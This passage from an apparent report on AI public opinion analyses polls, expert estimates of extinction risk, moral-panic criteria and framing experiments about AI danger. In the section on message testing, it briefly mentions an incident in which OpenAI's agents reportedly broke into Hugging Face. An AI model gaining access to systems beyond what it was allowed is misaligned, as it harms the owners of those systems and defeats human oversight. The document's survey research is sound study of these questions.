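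Even so, people don't seem to spend much time worrying about AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last among 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll was for a new organisation started by Alex Bores, a former candidate for Congress whom the AI industry had opposed, and the organisation would surely have preferred AI to rank higher. AI came 29th out of 39 on Blue Rose's longer list, though it had risen more than any other issue in a year.

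### Democrats, Republicans and the young

In every poll with a party breakdown, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but the gap varied widely. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Economist/YouGov's figures in October were 82% and 59%.

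The gap between the parties has probably widened. In January, 64% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "too quickly" when Fox News asked a similar question about pace. Eight months later, AP-NORC's figure was the same for Republicans but 12 points higher for Democrats. Navigator Research found at the end of 2025 that slightly more Democrats still viewed AI favourably than unfavourably. Democrats' views seem to have changed more in 2026 than Republicans' views.

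Most Republicans took the wary side in every poll about the pace of AI that gives party figures, except the CBS poll. In that poll, only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop, compared with 68% of Democrats. President Trump had rejected a slowdown a few days before. CBS asked what companies should do, not how people felt, and a Republican can feel that AI is moving too fast without wanting to side with Dario Amodei against the president.

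Democrats and Republicans differ much less on whether humans should stay in control. AP-NORC found that similar shares of each party called it a high priority. The AI Policy Institute found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. More people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI (39%) than trusted the Democrats more (23%) or the Republicans more (21%).

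The evidence about age seems contradictory. In Blue Rose's March report, people aged 18 to 34 were the most optimistic age group, with 47% optimistic and 36% pessimistic, while people over 65 leaned towards pessimism. But in Gallup's May survey, 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024, and the rise in the past year was bigger than in any other age group. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

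Differences in the questions may explain some of this, since a person can be hopeful about the technology's future and still think it does harm now. But Blue Rose used online panels, which can be especially unreliable for young people, as the absurd result about the Holocaust shows. Gallup and AP-NORC drew random samples, so their finding that young people are worried is more likely to be right. Jobs are an obvious reason for that worry, since only 5% of young adults told Gallup that AI would increase the number of jobs, down from 14% a year earlier.

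### When opinion turned

Whether polls show Americans turning against AI depends on the starting year. In 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, Gallup found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. That share fell to 31% in 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026, so the backlash since 2025 has only returned opinion to roughly its 2023 level. Pew's series starts earlier and shows a larger shift. In 2021, people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one, and that ratio has since more than doubled.

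The change over the past two years is clearer. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55% in the year to March. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. AI use rose along with these concerns. Over the year to March, the share who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

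Most of this happened before Jacob Coxon resigned. The events of September 2026 brought superintelligence to an enormous audience but hardly changed the general measures. Quinnipiac's figure for more harm than good was 53% at the end of that month, slightly lower than in March, and Economist/YouGov's figure was 71% in both May and October. The uproar did not create the majority who say that AI is moving too fast, though it may have changed what they mean by it.

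### Outside the United States

The most detailed international survey covered 24,493 people in 11 countries between 2024 and 2025. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that majorities in every country supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain.

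The survey also presented people with different consequences of using AI at work. Support for strict rules was highest when jobs disappeared without any extra profit for the firm, and much lower when the technology also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but both groups' answers changed depending on what happened to jobs. The interviews took place well before the arguments of 2026, so they show that many people outside America wanted AI regulated before most of them had heard of recursive self-improvement. Governments have been moving towards deregulation, but a separate survey in six countries by AlgoSoc, a research programme, found citizens much less keen on it than their leaders.

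Opinion of AI is more favourable in parts of Asia. When the polling firm Ipsos asked in 2024 whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its respondents in China and Indonesia are more urban and better educated than the general population. That probably exaggerates the difference, but it is unlikely to account for all 44 points between China and the United States. However, people who like existing AI products may still dislike the idea of superintelligence, which the question did not cover. South Korea's support for a watchdog also shows that Asia is not uniformly enthusiastic. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of research mostly from North America and Europe, warns against generalising its findings to other regions.

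### What an answer is worth

Many people will give pollsters an opinion on a subject they know nothing about. In 1978 the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati whether to repeal the "Public Affairs Act", which the researchers had made up, and about a third expressed a view. People can at least read about superintelligence, but most have never had to decide what they think of it, and many work out an answer during the interview from whatever the question brings to mind. This is why a few words about safety could make such a large difference in September.

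People's answers can also be inconsistent. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves it safe. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of people must have supported both, even though a pause would stop development altogether. These people probably want caution and have no particular policy in mind.

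People's answers about what they want deserve more weight than their forecasts. Most voters (61%) expect humans to lose most or all control of a superintelligence, but this is no evidence that humans would, because voters know less about the subject than the researchers who disagree. The 68% who want humans to make the major decisions, however, know best what they want. They could change their minds after living with an AI that governed well, as some passengers do after a few trips in a driverless car, but until then a builder who thinks they would come to like it is also making a forecast.

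Few pollsters ask what people would give up to slow AI down. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but many people already think AI is going too fast, and for them a slowdown is hardly a sacrifice. Fox News came closer to testing the administration's argument in December 2025, when it asked voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 chose the careful approach, even though the question mentioned China. But Fox did not tell voters that China would win if America was careful, and many may have assumed that America could be careful and stay ahead.

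## Whether the fear is out of proportion

The reaction to AI in 2025 and 2026 clearly has some of the five features on Goode and Ben-Yehuda's checklist for a moral panic: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility. Critics who call it a panic mostly argue that it is disproportionate, and whether they are right depends on how dangerous AI is.

### Concern, hostility and consensus

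Polls turned more negative between 2025 and 2026, crowds marched, and members of Congress proposed bans. This easily meets the criterion of concern, even though Gallup had found Americans about as worried in 2023.

The criterion of hostility is also met, but only mildly. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and campaigners say much worse about them. But Goode and Ben-Yehuda meant hostility toward people whom respectable society treats as enemies, and AI leaders don't seem to be treated that way. Investors, for example, spent a record sum on Anthropic's shares in November.

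The consensus criterion doesn't require a majority. The 38% of Americans who are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival are a sizeable part of society, and they clearly think the threat is real and serious. The criterion also requires that they blame the builders, which can't be decided yet. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who was responsible for addressing 24 kinds of risk from AI. The experts gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. The public may agree, but a person can think that a company ought to fix a problem without regarding the company as a villain.

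### How dangerous experts think AI is

The usual way to estimate the danger is to ask people who know the technology. The table uses four main sources. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the methods of Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel questioned in May and June 2026. Rethink Priorities polled the American public, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers an audience at Harvard.

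| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023, different wording | The same, because humans cannot control AI | No date | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |
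| Leading figures in AI safety, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | About 50% |
| American public | Extinction | 2100 | About 15% |

The safety leaders and the Harvard audience had chosen to attend events on the subject, so their high figures are weak evidence of what other people think. The Harvard question also included the word "unimpeded", which may have raised the answers further.

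The researchers disagree more than the median suggests. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of their answers to the main question ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. Evan Hubinger's number was therefore not unusual, but he set a ten-year deadline and most of them did not.

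Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, and their answers clustered tightly around 10%. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models are probably repeating what people have published. Someone who asks a chatbot about the danger may therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree on 10%.

Some individual insiders give even higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His estimate might be much lower if there were a slowdown.

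The wording of the question also matters a great deal. The researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction or disempowerment at 5% when asked about any cause, but at 10% when asked only about human inability to control AI. As a group, their answers were inconsistent, because one cause can't be more likely than all causes together. No individual researcher was inconsistent, since each version was answered by different researchers, chosen at random.

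A survey run alongside a forecasting tournament in 2022 produced a far bigger effect. The organisers asked 912 college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

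AI Impacts doubts that its researchers were confused in this way. Someone who thought the chance was tiny but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject were more likely to have compared AI with other rare disasters, yet their estimates were similar to the other researchers' or slightly higher. This is a good defence of the researchers' answers, but it does little to defend the public's.

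Scientific American criticized the survey in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and critics often suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Only 15% of those invited did. But the invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. AI Impacts admits a more serious weakness. The researchers were assessing a broader claim than "AI could kill all humans", so nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and some written comments suggest it could be a small part.

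Knowing which experts to trust would help us judge whether the fear is out of proportion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. Learning about the dangers may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn about them.

Forecasters' track records haven't settled whether the fear is out of proportion either. In a 2022 tournament, specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, put it at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Both groups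 had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. This makes the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk less reassuring, although a person can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it is.

### Whether laypeople exaggerate

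Most comparisons find the public more pessimistic than the experts. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) reports a survey of 120 AI experts and 400 American voters about 18 scenarios. The voters rated the risks as both more likely and more harmful. But the two groups had a similar sense of the risks' relative scale, and both considered the collapse of civilisation less likely than economic or ethical harms but much worse. The study could not determine whether the voters were overestimating the risks or the experts were underestimating them.

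*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) also found that 119 academics saw less risk and more benefit across 71 possible developments in AI than 1,110 laypeople did. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5% of experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

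The gap reverses when people estimate the chance of a specific disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. A panicked public would be expected to give the highest figure. Many people seem to dislike AI more than the experts do, but one likely explanation for the public's lower estimate is that it expects less of the technology. The public thought AI would take until 2037 to complete software tasks that experts expected by 2030, and weaker AI would probably cause fewer disasters.

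The public's estimates of the likelihood of extinction also look less extreme than a median of 15% suggests, because the most common answer in the Rethink Priorities poll was about 1%. Many people thought extinction very unlikely, while others gave much higher figures, as the researchers did.

A gap between experts and laypeople doesn't prove that laypeople are ignorant. Earlier research that Brauner and colleagues review suggests that people's views on nuclear waste depend more on their moral values than on what they know. Experts are often more worried than the public about health risks such as smoking and obesity.

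### Aircraft, reactors and a one-in-ten chance

Suppose the estimates are right. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year, because a 98.95% chance of surviving each year gives about a 90% chance of surviving all ten. A 1% risk over ten years is about 0.1% a year. The table compares both with risks that people accept or regulators allow.

| Accepted risk | Chance per year | 1% over ten years is higher by | 10% over ten years is higher by |
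|---|---|---|---|
| Dying in a crash, for someone who takes ten airline flights a year | 1 in 1.4 million | 1,400 times | 14,000 times |
| A large early release of radiation from one reactor (US benchmark) | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Death of a member of the public because of an industrial hazard (British limit) | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times | 100 times |

The first row uses the worldwide record for 2018 to 2022, when about one passenger died for every 13.7 million who boarded. The second row understates the difference, since a release of radiation would not kill everyone. British regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once, and consider an industrial accident with 50 or more deaths intolerable if its risk exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A 1% risk of extinction over a decade is about 1 in 1,000 a year, five times that limit, and extinction would kill more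 than eight billion people.

A famous figure for how much extinction risk a scientist would accept comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, which the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959. By her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. A 1% chance is more than 3,000 times that.

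AI builders have two good replies. The first is that airline risk is calculated from actual crashes, while an estimate for superintelligence is only somebody's judgement. That is true, but Hubinger's estimate would have to be about 100 times too high for the real risk to be as low as the British limit. The second is that people accept more risk for a bigger benefit. An average American has about a 0.9% chance of dying each year. The risk Hubinger estimates would more than double that, but a superintelligence that cured most diseases might greatly reduce it. A seriously ill person could reasonably take that gamble, though it would be harder to justify taking it on behalf of a healthy child.

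Whether the fear is out of proportion depends heavily on the estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If such a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, roughly the minimum that counted, each person's risk would be about 1 in 56,000 a year with slow progress and 1 in 4,500 with rapid progress. The British limit of 1 in 10,000 lies between the two. College graduates' answer of 1 in 30 million would make the risk negligible and almost any alarm excessive.

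The same experts thought AI would account for about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century if it progressed rapidly. If they are right, the public, which ranks AI last among 13 political issues, is reacting too little.

The tone of the debate doesn't show whether the fear is out of proportion. A columnist who calmly dismisses a 10% risk may be reacting less proportionately than a protester who screams about it. People can't settle the question until they agree on the danger, but most published expert estimates are high enough to justify serious alarm.

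The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, a level that many risk management frameworks would treat as "intolerable". But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cause that much damage. Quoting the result as a 10% chance of extinction would exaggerate the experts' estimates.

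### A spike in attention, but not in opinion

The volatility criterion requires a sudden eruption that soon subsides. Axios described an "online panic" in September 2026, and Jacob Coxon's post gained its audience suddenly. But general polls hardly moved that month, so attention met the first part of the criterion while opinion did not.

It is too early to know whether the attention will subside. Campaigners were still marching and signing statements in late November, but they would probably do so even if everyone else had lost interest. Monthly counts of news stories and web searches would be a better guide than the view count of one thread, which keeps rising even after most people have stopped reading it.

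### Gene splicing, nuclear power and modified crops

Some earlier alarms about science faded within a few years and others lasted for decades. The closest parallel to AI began when biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest work. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume it, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments.

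That did not satisfy Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for such experiments. The mayor invoked Frankenstein, and some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the plan. In July 1976 the city council imposed a moratorium on the riskier research. A panel of residents studied the research for months and recommended allowing it with extra safeguards, which the council did in February 1977. The federal government began to relax its own rules the next year. Bacteria with a human gene were soon making insulin for diabetics, and nobody has traced an epidemic to the kind of work that Cambridge suspended. The fear now looks exaggerated, but the precautions did little harm. The scientists who raised the alarm were also the first to stop their own experiments, unlike today's AI builders.

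People feared that nuclear power would bring meltdowns, cancer and waste that stayed dangerous for thousands of years. They blamed the electricity companies and the US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted reactors while also regulating them. Congress split up the commission in 1974. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators demanded better training and emergency plans. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, killing about 30 people within months, and UN agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of those most exposed would eventually die from the radiation. Italy and Germany later closed all their nuclear power plants.

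Even counting Chernobyl, nuclear power has killed hundreds of times fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity. Some of the fear was therefore excessive, and it probably led to deaths wherever coal replaced reactors. But reactors could explode, and one reason so few did may be that frightened people demanded safety rules, so the good safety record doesn't show that they were panicking.

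Opponents of genetically modified food feared new allergies, poisons and the spread of altered genes to wild plants. Their main target was Monsanto, the American seed and chemicals company. The European Union approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004, and then required labels and a record of where each ingredient came from. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no good evidence that the modified crops on sale were less safe to eat than ordinary ones. They also found that weeds resistant to weedkiller had become a serious problem for farmers. The evidence has given little support to the fears about health, but many opponents also objected to a few companies controlling the seed supply, an objection that feeding trials could not settle.

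These cases don't show that the alarm about AI will fade too. None of them involved a builder who publicly put the chance of its technology killing everyone at one in ten, and the sample leaves out alarms that proved right. In 1924, for example, five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made an additive for petrol. Yandell Henderson of Yale and Alice Hamilton of Harvard warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public as well. Sales stopped for about a year, until a government panel found no good grounds for a ban. The industry insisted that its critics prove the harm first, and two generations of children breathed the lead before the critics could do so.

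## Whether framing changes opinions

To isolate a message's effect on opinion, researchers have to control who sees it. General polls on AI hardly moved after Jacob Coxon's thread reached an enormous audience in September 2026, but the thread may still have persuaded people who read it. Most people never did, and other news may have pushed opinion the other way. Polling only his readers wouldn't isolate the effect either, because people who follow arguments about AI on X differ from everyone else.

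### How a framing experiment works

Researchers recruit a large number of people and let a computer assign each of them at random to read a message or to join a control group that reads nothing. Everybody then answers the same questions. If the groups are large, random assignment makes them similar in age, politics and earlier worries about AI, so a gap in their answers that is too big for chance must come from the message:

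average effect = mean answer of those who saw the message − mean answer of the control group

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans in February 2024. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. All participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely AI was to cause such a catastrophe or be capable of causing one. Those who had read the headlines gave ratings 0.28 points higher, on average, than the control group.

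An effect of 0.28 could mean that 28 in every 100 readers gave a rating one point higher than they otherwise would have, and the rest didn't change. The same average would result if 40 went up a point and 12 went down a point. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 750 people. If the ratings also had a standard deviation of 1.2, which is typical for a five-point scale, the margin of error is about 0.12, and the true effect probably lies between 0.16 and 0.40.

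That is a large effect for political persuasion. When Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 political advertisements on about 34,000 Americans, the average advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. But voters usually have firmer views about presidential candidates than about AI.

Participants in these experiments are paid to read a message once and usually answer questions a few minutes later. The results show how the message affects people who pay attention to it, but not how many would have read it by choice or what they will think in a month.

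### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

James O'Sullivan and other critics say that framing changes opinions. Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They published their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results. One group read headlines about extinction, another about AI's present harms, and another about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would read about different things in similar prose.

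In June 2024, with 4,800 new participants, the extinction headlines again raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe, this time by 0.25 points. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms such as bias and misinformation, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the headlines' effect on those ratings. The p-value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses, is the probability of a gap at least as big as the one observed if the headlines had no effect.

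| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| How serious they would be | 1–10 | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |
| How likely they are within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics. It narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance and did not appear in the larger experiment. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so even if the headlines had no effect, they would expect three or four results to pass that threshold by chance before the adjustment. The only clear effect on present harms was in the opposite direction. People who had read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing such harms.

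This is good evidence that individual readers can worry about both. But O'Sullivan's complaint was largely about governments and funders, and a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Which warnings persuade

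Longer warnings also change some opinions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about catastrophic dangers, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. The evidence for a change was very strong, although this part of the study had no control group. They also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but they answered different questions about testing before and after reading, which may explain some of the drop.

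The other 718 participants read neutral articles about AI. Some versions described AI in human terms, for example by saying that nobody understands how models "think", and others did not. The wording made little or no difference. This gives campaigners some reason to doubt that more dramatic language will help them, though describing AI in human terms is very different from accusing someone of treachery.

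In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll, arguments that AI is dangerous raised people's estimates of the risk by an average of only about 1.3 percentage points. A fifth of participants raised their estimates, but 15% lowered them. The poll also included a dummy argument, whose only support for the claim that AI threatens humanity was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of eleven. People's ratings of how persuasive a message is can therefore be a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

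An appeal to expert opinion was the least effective at raising the estimates. That may be because it gave 5% as an example of what experts think, while participants' initial estimates averaged 24%.

Appeals to authority also had limited success in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious, a message-testing firm, was looking for a way to build support for AI safety rules, and its summary does not name a client. It played scripts to small groups who turned a dial to show their reactions. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which largely convinced liberals but not conservatives. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard the story, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

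A real incident may well persuade people who distrust the executives giving the warnings. But Engagious had no control group and changed other parts of the script at the same time. Participants found its optimistic script about AI weak, though a firm working for the other side might have written a better one.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. A moderator then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 of roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%.

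The rise looks bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the study counts everyone in a range as being at its midpoint, so the median had to jump from 50% to 70% as soon as it crossed into the next range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down. The changes also varied with how much people had already heard about the subject:

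| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

It makes sense that newcomers moved most, because they had heard the fewest arguments before. But there were only ten experts, and two changed their answers. The organisers also waited until after the event to ask participants how familiar they were with the subject, and the hour of discussion might have affected how expert they felt.

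The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the rise came from Soares's arguments. Some people might have changed their answers simply because they had thought about the question for an hour, or because they wanted to agree with the speaker. Forty people who answered beforehand were not among those matched afterwards, and if they were less impressed, the study overstates the change. Soares and the moderator wrote the study together.

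A self-selected audience also cannot show how a typical American would respond. To solve both problems, the organisers would have had to recruit a cross-section of the public, invite a random half to the talk, and question everyone twice.

### Jobs and China

Many campaigners think they should talk about jobs instead of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to compare 18 messages on six themes and pick those most likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Jobs came first, children also did well, and extinction came last. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI. The study ranked the messages but didn't measure their effect. A message that ranks last may still change minds, and the dummy argument about music is a reason not to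 assume that the top-ranked message will.

In controlled experiments, framing AI as a threat to jobs has had modest effects on opinion. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes one from March 2024, in which participants read that AI threatening many kinds of job would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group saw no date. Even the prospect of losing work soon did little to worry people. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, called their beliefs "stubborn". However, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which presenting AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

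Politicians who oppose a slowdown usually talk about China, but less experimental evidence exists on whether this persuades people. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early experiment with messages about an arms race, and concludes that people who warn about the dangers of a race need to explain the policy trade-offs. Otherwise, voters can support both beating China and cooperating with it.

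The argument about China probably appeals more to Republicans. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of them thought it important for America to lead in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. Some conservative men in Engagious's groups worried that China would not restrain itself if America did, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. This was a poll, not an experiment, so it can't show whether mentioning China changed anyone's answer.

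### Blame and betrayal

None of these experiments tested the betrayal frame. A direct test would give everyone the same facts about an AI company, then tell one randomly assigned group that its leaders are reckless and the other that they have betrayed humanity. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 points on a five-point scale, assuming the same spread of answers as before.

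Among tested messages, the closest to the betrayal frame is an advertisement by Blue Rose Research, which works for Democrats. Its line about those who refuse to protect workers, "They work for the bots. We work for you," accuses them of disloyalty to American workers rather than to humanity. Blue Rose pooled experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. But the experiments measured support for a party, not opinions of AI builders. The script also included promises of guaranteed jobs, health care and housing, so the line about the bots may have had little to do with the advertisement's success.

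Politicians are using such villains more often. Free Systems' *AI is the Democratic Party's Next Villain* examines about 280,000 fundraising emails and finds that attacks on billionaires are slowly merging with attacks on AI. Campaigns can see which emails bring in money, so they may have good reasons to use this language. But donors are already on their side, so their donations may not show that it changes opinions.

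Fear of AI does not necessarily lead people to blame its developers. Hou and colleagues asked participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. After reading about catastrophe, people blamed developers about as much as before. However, some of the harms were trivial, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours.

Blame may not change what people want the government to do, either. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) told people in four countries about the costs and benefits of a firm's decision to automate. The information affected how fair people thought the decision was, but their policy preferences changed little.

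The betrayal frame might increase support for regulation by reducing trust in AI companies. In the 2023 American survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed, people who trusted the companies less were more supportive of restrictions. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Neither result shows what would happen if trust fell. Most Americans already distrust the leaders of AI companies, so accusers have fewer people to convince.

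A 2003 paper by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff offers indirect evidence. It reported that people wanted harsher punishment for a harm when the culprit had been responsible for preventing it. Many even preferred a less effective airbag to a safer one with a tiny chance that the airbag itself would kill the driver. If the same reaction applies to AI, a charge of betrayal should hurt a company that promised safety more than one that never did. But Koehler and Gershoff studied people and products with a specific duty to protect someone, and a duty of loyalty to humanity is much vaguer.

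The American "truth" campaign against smoking shows that attacking an industry can work. From 2000 its advertisements told teenagers that tobacco companies had deceived and manipulated them. Smoking among school students fell from 25.3% to 18% between 1999 and 2002, and Matthew Farrelly and his colleagues attributed about 22% of the fall, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. They compared places where teenagers saw more or fewer of the advertisements, which is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The campaign also had documents proving that the companies had lied, and it asked teenagers to give up cigarettes rather than support a law.

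Moral outrage helps a message spread, but mostly among people who already agree with it. William Brady and his colleagues studied more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets, mainly from the writer's own political side. Calling someone a traitor might therefore increase a post's views while persuading few new people.

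### Outside the laboratory

Experiments usually present people with only one side. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments beneath its arguments, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates of the risk and only seven raised them. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman had earlier found that equally strong opposing frames tend to cancel out. Outside experiments, people will probably hear both sides, because the AI industry can afford to answer every accusation.

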